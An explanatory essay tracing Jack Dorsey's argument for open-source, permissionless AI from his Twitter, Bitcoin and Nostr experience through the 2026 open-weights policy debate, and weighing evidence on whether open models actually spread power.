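# Jack Dorsey's case for open-source AI against control by a few companies

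## Where did Dorsey's distrust of central control come from?

Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, argues that a few companies are building AI tools that everyone will come to depend on, and that nobody outside those companies can check how the tools work. He wants AI that anyone can run, inspect and build on without permission from a company or government.

Dorsey started Twitter in 2006 with three others and was twice its chief executive (Bove, 2022, *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey reveals his ‘biggest regret’*). His second term ended in November 2021, according to The Independent, and Elon Musk bought the company eleven months later and renamed it X. Dorsey now runs Block, formerly named Square, which handles card payments for shops under the Square name and owns Cash App, a phone app for sending, spending and borrowing money that had 60 million monthly users in September 2026. Block also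 sells bitcoin to Cash App customers, makes bitcoin-mining equipment and held about $772 million of bitcoin at the end of that month, according to the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026). Dorsey therefore has a financial interest in Bitcoin as well as convictions about it, though the bitcoin business brought in only $52 million of Block's $3.24 billion gross profit in the third quarter.

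Open source software, such as the Linux operating system at the core of Android phones, is software whose code anyone may inspect, use, change and redistribute. AI models are harder to open up, because their behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training. A model has open weights when its developer publishes those numbers for download, even if the training data and code stay private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model runs on the phone. Mozilla also checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. People who speak of "open-source AI" therefore usually mean open weights.

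A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its owner's service and on the owner's terms, as people use OpenAI's models through ChatGPT. A protocol is a shared set of technical rules that anyone can build on and no single company has to run. Email works this way, which is why a Gmail user can write to an Outlook user. Permissionless means that anyone can use and extend something without approval. Anyone can put up a website, for example, but Apple must approve an app before it appears in the iPhone's App Store.

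### Twitter, the protocol that became a company

In August 2022 Dorsey tweeted that his biggest regret about Twitter was "that it became a company". When asked what he had originally wanted it to be, he answered "a protocol".

Dorsey thinks Twitter users lost the freedom that email users have to switch providers. If an email provider closes someone's account, they can open another elsewhere and keep writing to the same people. Twitter controlled the posts, the accounts and the software that determined who saw what, so anyone who wanted something removed knew whom to pressure. Dorsey calls this a single point of failure.

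In *The End of Social Media*, an interview with Solana (2024) for the online publication Pirate Wires, Dorsey described how advertisers could influence Twitter through its shareholders, even without owning shares themselves. Twitter depended on brand advertising, the large image campaigns of companies such as Disney, and those advertisers cared mainly about Google and Facebook. In his example, Procter & Gamble or Unilever dislikes something on the platform and threatens to withdraw a budget worth a fifth of Twitter's revenue. If management refuses to give in, the advertiser withdraws the money, investors notice, and the share price drops from $70 to $30 (the figures are Dorsey's illustrations). Employees then leave for better pay, and the company becomes vulnerable to a takeover. Twitter had no dual-class shares, which give founders extra votes, and an activist investor bought in during 2020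 and sat on the board for a year and a half. Dorsey estimated that salespeople made up more than half the staff, and they had a say in which features shipped.

Governments applied more direct pressure. Dorsey told Solana that India, Turkey, Russia and Nigeria had threatened Twitter's employees with arrest or raided their homes and offices, while demanding personal details of accounts that criticised those governments. Twitter compromised by hiding a post in one country and leaving it up everywhere else. This worked only while governments accepted it, and Australia's prime minister had just asked X to remove material worldwide.

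Dorsey set out three principles in his essay *a native internet protocol for social media* (2022), which was reprinted in a critical blog post, *Jack Dorsey Admits 'Biggest Mistake' Was Creating Authoritarian Censorship Toolbox* (2022). He argued that social media should withstand corporate and government control, that only authors should be able to remove what they wrote, and that moderation should work through ranking algorithms that users choose. Twitter had met none of these principles, and Dorsey took the blame. He wrote that his biggest mistake was building tools for the company, rather than its users, to manage the public conversation. He conceded that letting only authors remove posts raises "significant issues", but did not say what should happen to illegal material.

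This account relies mainly on Dorsey's own word, and his story has shifted. When Twitter banned Donald Trump in January 2021, he gave threats to physical safety as the reason. In 2024 he said that Twitter would probably have lost all its advertisers without the ban, and that the ban was right for the business but wrong for the internet. Both explanations may be true, but the commercial one better suits his case against central control. He also wrote in the 2022 essay that he gave up on his principles entirely once the activist investor arrived in 2020, yet in the 2024 interview he said the company had been "on the path" to ending permanent bans.

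Dorsey's distrust predates the ban. In December 2019, Masnick (2019) reported in *Can Jack Dorsey Reinvent the Internet by Making Twitter More Like Email?* that Dorsey planned to hire an independent team, Bluesky, to explore rebuilding Twitter as an open protocol. Square already paid independent developers to improve Bitcoin, and Dorsey wanted to do the same for social media. Twitter would become one of many apps on a system it did not control, and would compete with the others to offer the best view of that system.

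Twitter gave the Bluesky team $14 million. After Musk bid for Twitter, Bluesky's head, Jay Graber, turned it into a company with investors and a board, and it began banning people whom users wanted gone. Dorsey left the board in May 2024, saying that Bluesky was repeating Twitter's mistakes. A blog commentary, *An Interview With Jack Dorsey*, objects that those bans applied to Bluesky's own reference app. If so, Bluesky roughly matched Dorsey's plan for an app with rules on top of a protocol without them. His complaint would then hold only if nearly everyone used that one app, because a ban from it would work much like a ban from the whole network.

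### Bitcoin and Nostr

In his 2022 essay, Dorsey expected some readers not to trust a solution from him, and he agreed that nobody should have to trust one person with this. He wrote that the answer had to be "something akin to what bitcoin has shown to be possible".

Bitcoin is a ledger, a list of who has paid whom. A bank keeps such a list for its customers and so stops them from spending the same money twice. Bitcoin has no bank, and strangers who may be lying have to agree on one list. It works like this:

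1. A payer signs a message ("this amount to that address") with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, and nobody can forge it without the key.
2. The message spreads to thousands of computers. Each keeps its own copy of the ledger and rejects any payment of money already spent.
3. Some computers, the miners, gather new payments into a block. They then hunt for a number that, scrambled together with the block by a standard formula, gives a result below a set threshold. Only trial and error finds one, which costs electricity, but checking it takes an instant. This is proof of work.
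4. The first miner to succeed sends the block round and collects new bitcoin and fees. The other computers check the block and add it to their copies. Each block contains a fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old payment spoils every later block.
5. If two versions of the ledger circulate, the computers follow the one with more work behind it.

A cheat who wants to reverse a payment has to redo the block containing it and every later block, and overtake the honest miners. If the cheat has a share q of the computing power and the honest miners have p = 1 − q, the chance of eventually making up a gap of z blocks is (q/p)^z, as long as q is smaller than p. A cheat with a tenth of the power who is six blocks behind has about a 1 in 531,000 chance. A cheat with more than half the power always catches up eventually, so the design depends on no single party getting that much.

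Dorsey values this because there is nobody to "bring before Congress and yell at". But people still write the software. In *Nostr World* (2023), CEOInterviews' transcript of a March 2023 conference panel that included Dorsey, one speaker described Bitcoin's main program as itself a single point of failure, partly because its developers relied on GitHub, a code-hosting service that Microsoft owns.

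The conference was about Nostr, the social protocol that Dorsey took up as he lost faith in Bluesky. An anonymous Brazilian developer started it, and Dorsey has given it money. Nostr is much simpler than Bitcoin because strangers don't have to agree on a single order of posts. A user's app creates a public key, which serves as the identity other people follow, and a secret key, which signs every post. The app sends each signed post to several relays, which are servers that anyone may run. Readers' apps fetch posts from the relays they choose and check the signatures.

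A relay can refuse to carry a user's posts, but it cannot forge them or take away the user's identity. The user can add another relay and keep the same key and followers. On X, by contrast, an account is an entry in the company's database and exists only as long as the company keeps it there.

Dorsey calls Nostr "weird and hard to use". It has no help desk to restore a lost secret key and no central office to remove a swindler. One panelist at the 2023 session said that fear of scams made people hesitate to trade over Nostr, and hoped that users would vouch for one another. Another speaker warned that a few large apps could become gatekeepers for the whole network, the same problem as with Bluesky.

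### The web3 dispute

In December 2021, weeks after leaving Twitter, Dorsey criticized "web3", the fashionable name for an internet rebuilt on blockchains, which are shared ledgers of the kind Bitcoin uses. Web3's promoters, who might have expected his support, said it would take power from the big technology companies and spread it among users. Dorsey told users that venture capital firms and the institutions whose money those firms invest owned web3, not them, and that it would "never escape their incentives". Kahn (2021), in *Web3 fans and venture investors return fire after Jack Dorsey’s disparaging tweet*, identified the likely target as Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that had put money into many web3 companies and into marketing the idea.

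Balaji Srinivasan, a former partner at the firm, replied that Twitter too had begun as a protocol before corporate and political incentives led it into censorship, and that web3 could be better, though this wasn't guaranteed. Dorsey replied that this was false because Twitter had been a corporation with corporate incentives "from day 1", and that web3 has the same incentives but "hides it under 'decentralization'". Chris Dixon, a partner at the firm, also responded, arguing that Bitcoin made good digital gold but that other important applications needed other blockchains.

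Dixon may well be right about what the other blockchains can do, but Dorsey was asking who can control them. Kahn gives Dorsey some support, noting that a start-up's investors sometimes hold a majority of its cryptocurrency. Kahn also cites a study which found that 0.01% of bitcoin holders controlled 27% of all bitcoin. Those holdings carry no vote on what enters the ledger, so the study shows concentrated wealth more than concentrated control.

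The reply to Srinivasan seems inconsistent with Dorsey's regret, eight months later, that Twitter "became" a company. The likeliest explanation is that early Twitter behaved like a protocol without being one. At the 2020 Oslo Freedom Forum, he recalled people telling the founders that it felt more like a protocol or a movement than a company (transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Jack Dorsey on decentralization*). But that feeling gave users no rights once the company's business needs changed. Dorsey judges a system by who can change it and who can pressure those people, regardless of what its promoters call it. He turned against Bluesky, a project he had launched, by that same standard.

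### Algorithms and free will

By 2024 Dorsey worried more about who decides whether people see a post than about who can delete it. X had a policy of "freedom of speech, not reach", which let it leave a post up but show it to fewer people. Dorsey told Solana that this was another tool of censorship, because the power had moved from the written rules to the ranking algorithm.

Dorsey took the thought further in early June 2024 at the Oslo Freedom Forum, a human-rights conference. In *The Power of Open Source* (Alden and Dorsey, 2024), he discussed money, social media and AI on stage with Lyn Alden, a financial analyst who writes about money and individual freedom. He called the free speech debate "a complete distraction" and said the real debate should be about free will. *Twitter founder Jack Dorsey warns social media algorithms are draining people* (Hetzner, 2024) reports his argument that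 people show a feed what interests them, the feed recommends things to be interested in, and each click strengthens the bias until it shapes what they want.

Publishing the code, as Musk had done at X, would not fix this. Dorsey considers even an open-source ranking algorithm a black box, because nobody can predict what it will show in a given case and its owner can change it at any time. Shibu's *Jack Dorsey Says Social Media Has an Algorithm Problem* describes his proposal for a marketplace of algorithms, where users would write their own or take one from someone they trust, apply it to an existing network and swap it whenever they liked. When critics asked why he had not said so while running Twitter, he answered that he had, and that Twitter was the first platform to let people switch the ranking off.

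Neither Hetzner nor Shibu reports any evidence from Dorsey that feeds weaken free will, and his own experience suggests otherwise. A month earlier, he had unfollowed more than 2,000 accounts on X, but the algorithm kept showing him the same people, and he liked the result slightly better than before. The case for choice doesn't depend on the claim about free will, because a person who dislikes a feed benefits from being able to replace it. It is less clear how much the public would benefit, since most people don't change their settings.

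In Oslo, Dorsey extended the argument to AI, saying, "Five companies are building tools that we will all become entirely dependent upon." He did not name them. He added that the tools were so complicated that people had no idea how to verify that they were correct or what they were doing. According to *Summarize of Jack Dorsey & Lyn Alden*, a listener's summary by NVP Navinpeep, he called for open-source AI as a counterweight, for the sake of transparency and accountability. It is strange to expect these from open-source AI if publishing a feed's code leaves the feed a black box, because a large AI model is harder to read than a feed. His Oslo argument about the freedom to switch applies more easily to AI, because a person who has downloaded a model can keep it, alter it or replace it, whatever its maker decides later.

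In another talk, which a listener partly transcribed that month in *Tech and Freedom* (Newton, 2024), Dorsey linked AI to Twitter and Bitcoin. He said people need permission for money, speech and now intelligence, and that more and more of that permission comes from corporations. Each corporation, he said, has one person at the top, whom a government can coerce and advertisers can threaten. Another listener's notes, *Jack Dorsey's 10 Key Ideas on Tech and Freedom*, record his three answers: Bitcoin for money, Nostr for speech, and open-source models for intelligence.

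## What does Dorsey argue about AI, and how has the argument changed?

In 2023 Dorsey argued for open AI models mainly as the head of a company that would rather not build its own. At a JP Morgan technology conference, he said he was "so thrilled" that open-source models were competing, because companies "whose first priority is not building AI models" could "compete on a level playing field". The quotations come from Livewire Markets' *What We Can Learn About AI from Jack Dorsey*. He almost certainly spoke on May 23, 2023, the date of GuruFocus' *Block Inc at JPMorgan Global Technology, Media and Communications Conference Transcript*.

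A leak had prompted his enthusiasm. That February Meta had offered LLaMA, a language model, to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put its weights on the public internet. Outside programmers quickly improved it, and Dorsey told the audience that their versions had passed GPT-3 and were approaching GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He said Block could "self-host" them, meaning run them on its own machines. He also called the model "completely open", but Meta's licence covered only research, so Block could not legally have built a product on it. Meta first allowed commercial use with Llama 2, two months later.

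An open model helps a company like Block because someone else has already paid for the initial training. Block can download the weights, train the model a little further on its own records and run the result without sending those records to OpenAI. Dorsey thought the records mattered most: "The true heart of what makes any AI model great is that data". Livewire Markets took this as good news for Block, which has a lot of data on what shops sell and how people spend. Companies would then have equal access to models, but those that already have plenty of data would have an advantage.

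Dorsey discussed regulation three weeks later, on June 12, in *Jack Dorsey Interview On RFK Jr. Elon Musk, AI Regulation, and More* (2023), an episode of the American political news show Breaking Points. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4. Dorsey considered a pause unrealistic, at least internationally. According to Al Jazeera's *Former Twitter CEO talks Musk takeover, censorship and AI threat*, he called it "absolutely critical that we all have access to these technologies" and wanted people to be able to build on them and see how they work.

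Al Jazeera reports that Dorsey thought regulation was needed as AI became "trendy", and that he acknowledged open-source ecosystems had always posed threats. The article quotes only that one word from him on regulation, so it is unclear what he wanted to regulate or how. He put his trust in "a balancing effect of people doing the right thing" and looking for ways to protect the technology and, ultimately, humanity. Open-source software often works like this, since many people who find a flaw report it or fix it, but he gave no reason to think enough people would do the same with a dangerous AI model.

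### Five companies and everybody's thoughts

A year later, Dorsey was talking less about Block's chances and more about what AI companies know about people. On May 22, 2024, he wrote on X that he had once thought Twitter was the closest thing to a global consciousness, but that "corporate ai models" now seemed to have taken its place because "they have far more access to public and private thoughts and questions". Futu, an online broker's news service, reproduced the post. Twitter mostly held what people were willing to say publicly, while people also ask chatbots about private matters, such as a lump they have found or a marriage they want to leave.

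Two weeks later, in Oslo, he warned about dependence on five companies. He had sounded less enthusiastic about AI in 2023, when he saw "a ton of hype" and expected many start-ups to fail. The two views are compatible, because failed start-ups would leave more of the market to the largest companies. But by the time he spoke in Oslo, he had begun to treat AI as something people could not do without.

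In July 2024 Dorsey endorsed *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published alongside the Llama 3.1 models. Zuckerberg wrote that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build on phones, and that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system again. He also argued that open models would stop power from concentrating in a few companies, and that Meta could afford to give its models away because its revenue did not depend on selling access to them.

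Much of this matches Dorsey's complaint about Twitter, but Llama was not permissionless. Its licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for approval, and Meta alone decided whether to release another version. Dorsey was backing a voluntary decision that Meta, a large advertising company, could reverse.

### The Africa Bitcoin Conference

Dorsey made the argument most broadly at the Africa Bitcoin Conference in December 2024. He argued that users work unpaid for the platforms, that five companies have locked up collective intelligence, and that people need to own the protocol layer.

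The complaint about unpaid work was new to Dorsey's case for open AI. People write posts, rate answers and correct mistakes, and companies use these contributions to improve products that they sell or fill with advertising. The complaint is stronger about everyone's contributions together than about any one person's, because hardly anyone's posts would be worth much alone, but a model trained on no human writing could not produce language. An obvious reply is that users get a free service in return.

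Opening the weights, however, would not pay anybody for that work. Meta and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, also trained their models on writing by people who received nothing for it. Those people can use an open model as they like, which is a real benefit, but a company with engineers and fast computers can do much more with it than most of them can. The complaint also applies to Block. If data is the heart of a good model, as Dorsey told the investors, then Block's customers supply that data for its models whenever they buy something.

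"Locked up" also needs qualification, because anyone can still read a public web page after a model has been trained on it. The companies control the trained model, which condenses billions of such pages into something that answers questions, and they can set its price, change it or withdraw it. Even that was only partly true by December 2024, because anyone could download the models of Meta, which most people would count among the five companies.

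Dorsey's call to own the protocol layer is the hardest part of his argument to apply to AI, because Nostr is only a set of rules, while a model is a file that takes a great deal of money to produce. He most likely wants open rules for connecting apps and personal data to any model, so that people can change models and keep everything else. They could then leave a company whose terms they disliked, as email users can, but they would still need a rival model to switch to, and someone would have to pay to train it.

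### "Open source everything"

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights and reportedly low development costs. Investors were alarmed, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training and running large models, lost $600 billion in market value. Dorsey posted "Open source everything" on X the following Monday. A day later, Block released goose, an AI agent that could run on R1 or on OpenAI's closed models. Schwartz (2025) reported both the post and the release in *Block launches open-source AI agent Goose*.

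Nothing suggests that Dorsey meant the slogan literally. If he had, it would cover training data, dangerous models and Block's own fraud-detection systems, which criminals could exploit if they were published. Manik Surtani, who led Block's open-source work, gave Schwartz a more usable version that week, saying "We want open by default to be a North Star". A default allows justified exceptions. In March 2025 Block announced that its AI research would use open-source technology to solve problems for "real people in the economy", but again did not promise to publish everything.

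In March 2026 Dorsey welcomed Nvidia's spending on open models. Nvidia has an interest in free models because they give people a reason to buy chips. By then Dorsey had applauded open models from Meta, DeepSeek and Nvidia. Each of these companies has a leader whom a government can summon, which was his objection to Twitter. Governments and shareholders can stop a company's next release, though they cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

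### The Open Weights letter

The policy dispute became concrete in July 2026. The Trump administration was considering a ban or limits on open-weight models, amid alarm about Chinese ones, according to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. Nvidia organised a public reply. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24, first appeared with 25 signatories, among them Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm that Dorsey had apparently been attacking in the web3 dispute. They asked American policymakers to:

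- give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power;
- invest in shared datasets, tools and methods of evaluation;
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, which they said would weaken competition or drive innovation abroad;
- treat distillation, the use of one model's answers to help train another, as a normal technique, and deal with unlawful copying from closed models through targeted laws and contracts.

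The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control a model after release and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models, and that outsiders can inspect an open model and fix its weaknesses. They added that closed models can also fail or be stolen, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure", a phrase Dorsey had earlier used about Twitter.

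The signatories wanted less than Dorsey did. They expected companies to keep the strongest models for "genuine frontier problems" and use cheaper, specialised ones for the rest. They did not demand open training data, and signing did not oblige anyone to publish a model. OpenAI and Google, which sell access to closed models, signed within days, as Masnick notes. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever seeking a ban and called for mandatory safety tests on all capable models, open or closed, according to Quartz (2026).

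The letter is also an appeal to the American government for help in leading the world, an odd choice for Dorsey, who wants technology to work without any government's approval. A start-up that trains its model on publicly funded computers may well have to accept conditions on that funding.

Block joined later and published its reasons on July 31. It argued that open weights let organisations run and change a model wherever they need to, own what they build on it, and avoid "paying per-task fees to a handful of providers" (Block, 2026). It said openness would also help outsiders find weaknesses. It called open source "a civic resource and a public good" and wrote that control over foundational technologies should be "broadly distributed rather than concentrated". It also promised to engage "constructively on reasonable safeguards".

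These are the company's words, and they combine Dorsey's commercial argument from 2023 with his political argument from 2024. The fees matter directly to Block. Payments Dive reported in August that Block had fully embraced open-source AI tools for writing software and other internal tasks, while its executives were still working out how to charge customers for AI products.

### Testing and a restricted release

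In September 2026, Dorsey backed independent testing of AI and restrictions that had a narrow justification, according to the cryptocurrency news site Decrypt. His support for testing fits the complaint he made in Oslo that nobody could verify the companies' tools, since an independent tester could check closed models as well as open ones.

Restrictions are harder to reconcile with Dorsey's principle. If a regulator can block a release until a model passes a test, the developer needs permission, however sensible the test. Dorsey could keep the principle by letting developers release models freely while testers publish their results, or by limiting the rule to a few specified dangers, such as help with making biological weapons. The phrase "narrowly justified" suggests the second option, but it could cover a wide range of laws.

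Block soon restricted access to one of its own models. On October 23 Dorsey announced Dessa, a speech model that can hold a conversation, and praised its demonstrations as "full of emotion, nuance, pauses, and a natural cadence". EconoTimes' *Block Limits Dessa Early Access to AI Safety Researchers* reports that Block opened it only to a limited group of safety researchers and gave no date for a public release. Block said it was interested in signs of pain or distress in a voice that a transcript does not capture.

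Block's restricted release shows that the company does not believe in releasing everything at once. But developers of open software often show unfinished work to a few people first, and Block may still publish Dessa's weights. The release also shows that Dorsey will accept limits on access for a while when Block sets them. It is little evidence of what he would accept from a regulator.

### The argument in steps

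Dorsey has never set the whole argument out in one place. It can be put together from his statements, with some gaps to fill:

1. Everyone will come to depend on AI tools. Dorsey said this in Oslo.
2. Five companies are building those tools, and the public cannot verify how they work. This is also from Oslo.
3. The companies' models draw on people's unpaid work and have access to their private thoughts. Dorsey made these points in the Africa talk and the May 2024 post.
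4. Governments and advertisers can put pressure on whoever runs a company. Dorsey drew this from Twitter and applied it to AI in 2024.
5. People who can run a model themselves escape that pressure. This is inferred; his remark about self-hosting comes closest.
6. Open models will stay good enough for people to rely on them. This is inferred too, from his enthusiasm for LLaMA and DeepSeek.
7. The harm that people do with open models will be smaller than the harm from leaving control with a few companies. This is inferred, and his "balancing effect" is the nearest he has come to defending it.

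Therefore AI should be open and usable without permission. The conclusion is Dorsey's own.

Dorsey's stated premises explain why control by a few companies is worrying. They do not show that open models are the right solution, because strict regulation or public ownership might also address the worry. His case for open models therefore depends on the inferred premises. Someone could accept everything he has said about the five companies and still reject his conclusion because they think open models will fall too far behind or that a few people will do terrible things with them.

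Dorsey's claim about government pressure on companies has the best evidence behind it, though some of that evidence is disputed. When he told Breaking Points that India had threatened to shut Twitter down, Al Jazeera reported that the Indian government called this an "outright lie". It is less certain that running a model at home removes the pressure, because most people will use an open model through a company's app or rented servers, and a government can pressure that company instead. Being able to move to another host would still be useful to these people, but they would not be independent of hosts altogether.

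### How much has changed?

Since 2023, Dorsey has consistently wanted everyone to be able to use AI, build on it, and see how it works. He first cited a company's need to compete, then added the public's dependence on five companies, and later argued that users have a claim to what they helped create. The commercial reason has remained part of the argument, and Block put it near the top of its 2026 statement.

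In 2026, Dorsey accepts more safeguards than his slogan "Open source everything" suggests. His position is much closer to what he reportedly told Breaking Points in June 2023, when he already thought some regulation was necessary. The slogan, posted during an excited week, looks like the exception. His 2026 commitment to independent testing is more specific than anything reported from 2023, so his position has probably changed a little.

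How far Dorsey's argument has changed depends on when he thinks a safeguard may apply. The Open Weights signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule is workable for an ordinary product because a regulator can order a recall after the first injuries. Nobody can recall published weights, so a regulator who waits for demonstrated harm will be too late to stop the model that caused it. Block signed the letter and also promised to discuss "reasonable safeguards", without defining them. Neither Block's statement nor the reported September remarks make clear whether Dorsey would let anyone stop a release before it causes harm.

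## Would open models take power away from a few firms?

Dorsey's case for open AI assumes that people who run a model themselves are unaffected by pressure on its maker, and that open models will stay good enough to rely on. He has not defended either assumption. By late 2026 there is evidence on both.

A firm that uses AI depends on chips and data centres, a developer that can afford to train a model, the trained weights, the agents and standards that connect the model to other software, and the applications people use every day. Publishing weights has weakened the big companies' control over the terms of access, but it has done little to change who owns the strongest models or who earns the money.

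### Chips and data centres

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the computer's fast memory. Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion weights, which take up 240 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each. Rounding them to 4 bits cuts that to 60 GB but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. The text the model is working on also takes up memory. A typical laptop has 16 or 32 GB, so even the rounded version needs an expensive workstation.

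Stronger models need more memory. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights running on two Apple desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. At 16 bits per weight, the model would take 1,632 GB, so it fits only if its weights are rounded to 10 bits or fewer. A small company could buy two such machines, but most households could not.

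Most users of large open models will therefore rent. Renting also tends to cost less per answer, because a data centre can read the weights from memory once and apply them to many customers' requests together, while a personal machine serves one person and sits idle overnight. Openness helps these users by letting hosts compete. Meta named seven services that offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release, and none of them can charge much above cost for long if customers can take the same weights elsewhere. But all the hosts need chips from a handful of makers, the largest of which is Nvidia.

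### Training, and why Bitcoin is a poor guide

Bitcoin spreads power by making it easy to check miners' work. A few pools of miners produce most of the blocks, but if one of them awarded itself extra coins, anyone with an ordinary computer and a large disk could detect it and reject the block.

The only comparably easy check on an AI model is to compare a file's digital fingerprint with the one its developer published. A match proves that the file is the one the developer published, but it does not show what was in the training data or how the model will answer a new question. Researchers who have the weights can run experiments that they could not run on a closed model, but these experiments take time and expertise.

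Open models are also funded differently from Bitcoin, which pays its miners automatically and so keeps running when any one of them quits. A developer usually earns nothing when somebody runs a downloaded copy of its model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million, and frontier models have become more expensive since. Open models therefore depend on sponsors who have some other reason to pay and who can stop funding them.

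Meta has changed its position on open models twice. In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued for them in the essay that Dorsey endorsed. A year later he wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", which SiliconANGLE (2025) read as a pullback. Meta then kept its new flagship, Muse Spark, closed. On August 10, 2026 Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*).

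Meta kept that promise in October with Muse Spark Open, though its licence has "limited commercial terms". It did not release Muse Wonder, a more advanced model it had by then. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Zuckerberg also said that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases (Axios, 2026, *Zuckerberg*). That may be sensible, but people who build on Meta's open models can use only what Meta and its board decide to release, which is probably less advanced than what Meta uses itself.

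Chinese developers kept publishing open models while Meta hesitated. Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that more than 20 Chinese open models would be better than the best Western one if not for Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American start-up Reflection. Having many sponsors protects users if one changes course, but it protects them less well if the Chinese government presses all Chinese developers to stop at once.

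### One firm, two models

Suppose a small software firm uses goose, Block's open-source agent, to fix bugs. A developer types a request, and goose sends it to a model with a list of tools it may use. The model replies with an instruction, perhaps to open a file. Goose carries it out, sends back the result and repeats this until the job is finished. The firm first connects goose to a closed model over the internet, then to Nemotron 3 Super on a machine in its own office.

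| | Closed model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The supplier can close the account, or a government can order it to | Nobody can switch the model off from outside |
| Price | The supplier can raise it | The firm pays for the machine, electricity and upkeep |
| Version | The supplier can alter or retire the model | The model stays the same until the firm replaces it |
| Data | The supplier decides what it keeps | The data can stay in the office |
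| Newer models | The supplier can withhold them | The developer can stop publishing them |
| Legality | The supplier's terms or the law can forbid a use | The licence or the law can forbid a use, but enforcing this is harder |
| goose | The firm keeps its copy | The firm keeps its copy |

Losing access is a practical risk. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the department had probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It was the first time the government had enforced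 export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The government feared that a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, could help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak had turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Whoever was right, customers had no say and no warning. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

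The order worked because every use of Fable passed through servers that Anthropic controlled. If the weights had been public, the government could have told Anthropic to take down the files and barred American hosts from offering them, but copies abroad and in people's offices would have kept running. This supports Dorsey's premise about escaping pressure, at least for people who run the model themselves.

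The firm in the example could have kept working that evening without open weights, though. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and goose can run on another company's closed model. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports on a gateway that passes businesses' requests to many AI labs and lets them switch models by changing one line of code. When Fable came back, its daily volume on the gateway returned almost exactly to its earlier level. But nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before, so many of the original users had apparently switched to something else.

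An agent that works with any model therefore protects a firm against losing one supplier. Open weights also protect it against losing all closed suppliers at once, which matters most to customers outside the United States. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summarized the lesson they might draw from the episode as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI."

That protection matters only if the open model can do the work. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, compared models on benchmarks and user ratings. They found that open models averaged 89.6% of closed models' performance and usually caught up with a newly released closed model within 13 weeks, down from 27 a year earlier (reported by Eastwood in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*). For most purposes, this supports Dorsey's premise that open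 models will stay good enough. But closed models still lead on reasoning and complex agent work (Carey, 2026, *Mozilla Report*), and the firm uses goose for agent work.

### A third of the work, 4% of the money

Mozilla announced in 2026 that open models do roughly a third of the world's AI work but bring in only 4% of the revenue. That work is measured in tokens, the pieces of text, about a word long, that models read and write and that companies charge for. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* (2026) says that the third is a share of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. OpenRouter handles about 1% of spending on running AI models, and its customers like to switch between models. Its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT directly and firms that run open models on their own machines.

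Mozilla's figure of 4% of revenue for open models probably comes from an earlier period than its figure of a third of tokens. Nagle and Yue found that closed models took nearly 96% of OpenRouter's revenue between May and September 2025, when open models had only about 20% of the tokens. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* also pairs 4% of revenue with 20% of tokens when it cites Mozilla. Closed models then cost $1.86 per million tokens on average and open ones 23 cents. At those prices, a third of the tokens would bring in about 6% of the revenue. Open models do earn a much smaller share of revenue than their share of tokens, as Mozilla says, but the exact size of the gap is doubtful.

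Vercel's figures are newer and come from one period. In July 2026, open-weight models handled 36% of the tokens on its gateway and took 8.6% of the spending, more than double their share in June. DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from under 1% in April to a quarter in July. The four largest frontier labs still collected 89% of the spending, and Anthropic alone collected 65%. Vercel values every request at list price and counts only four open-weight developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), all of them Chinese.

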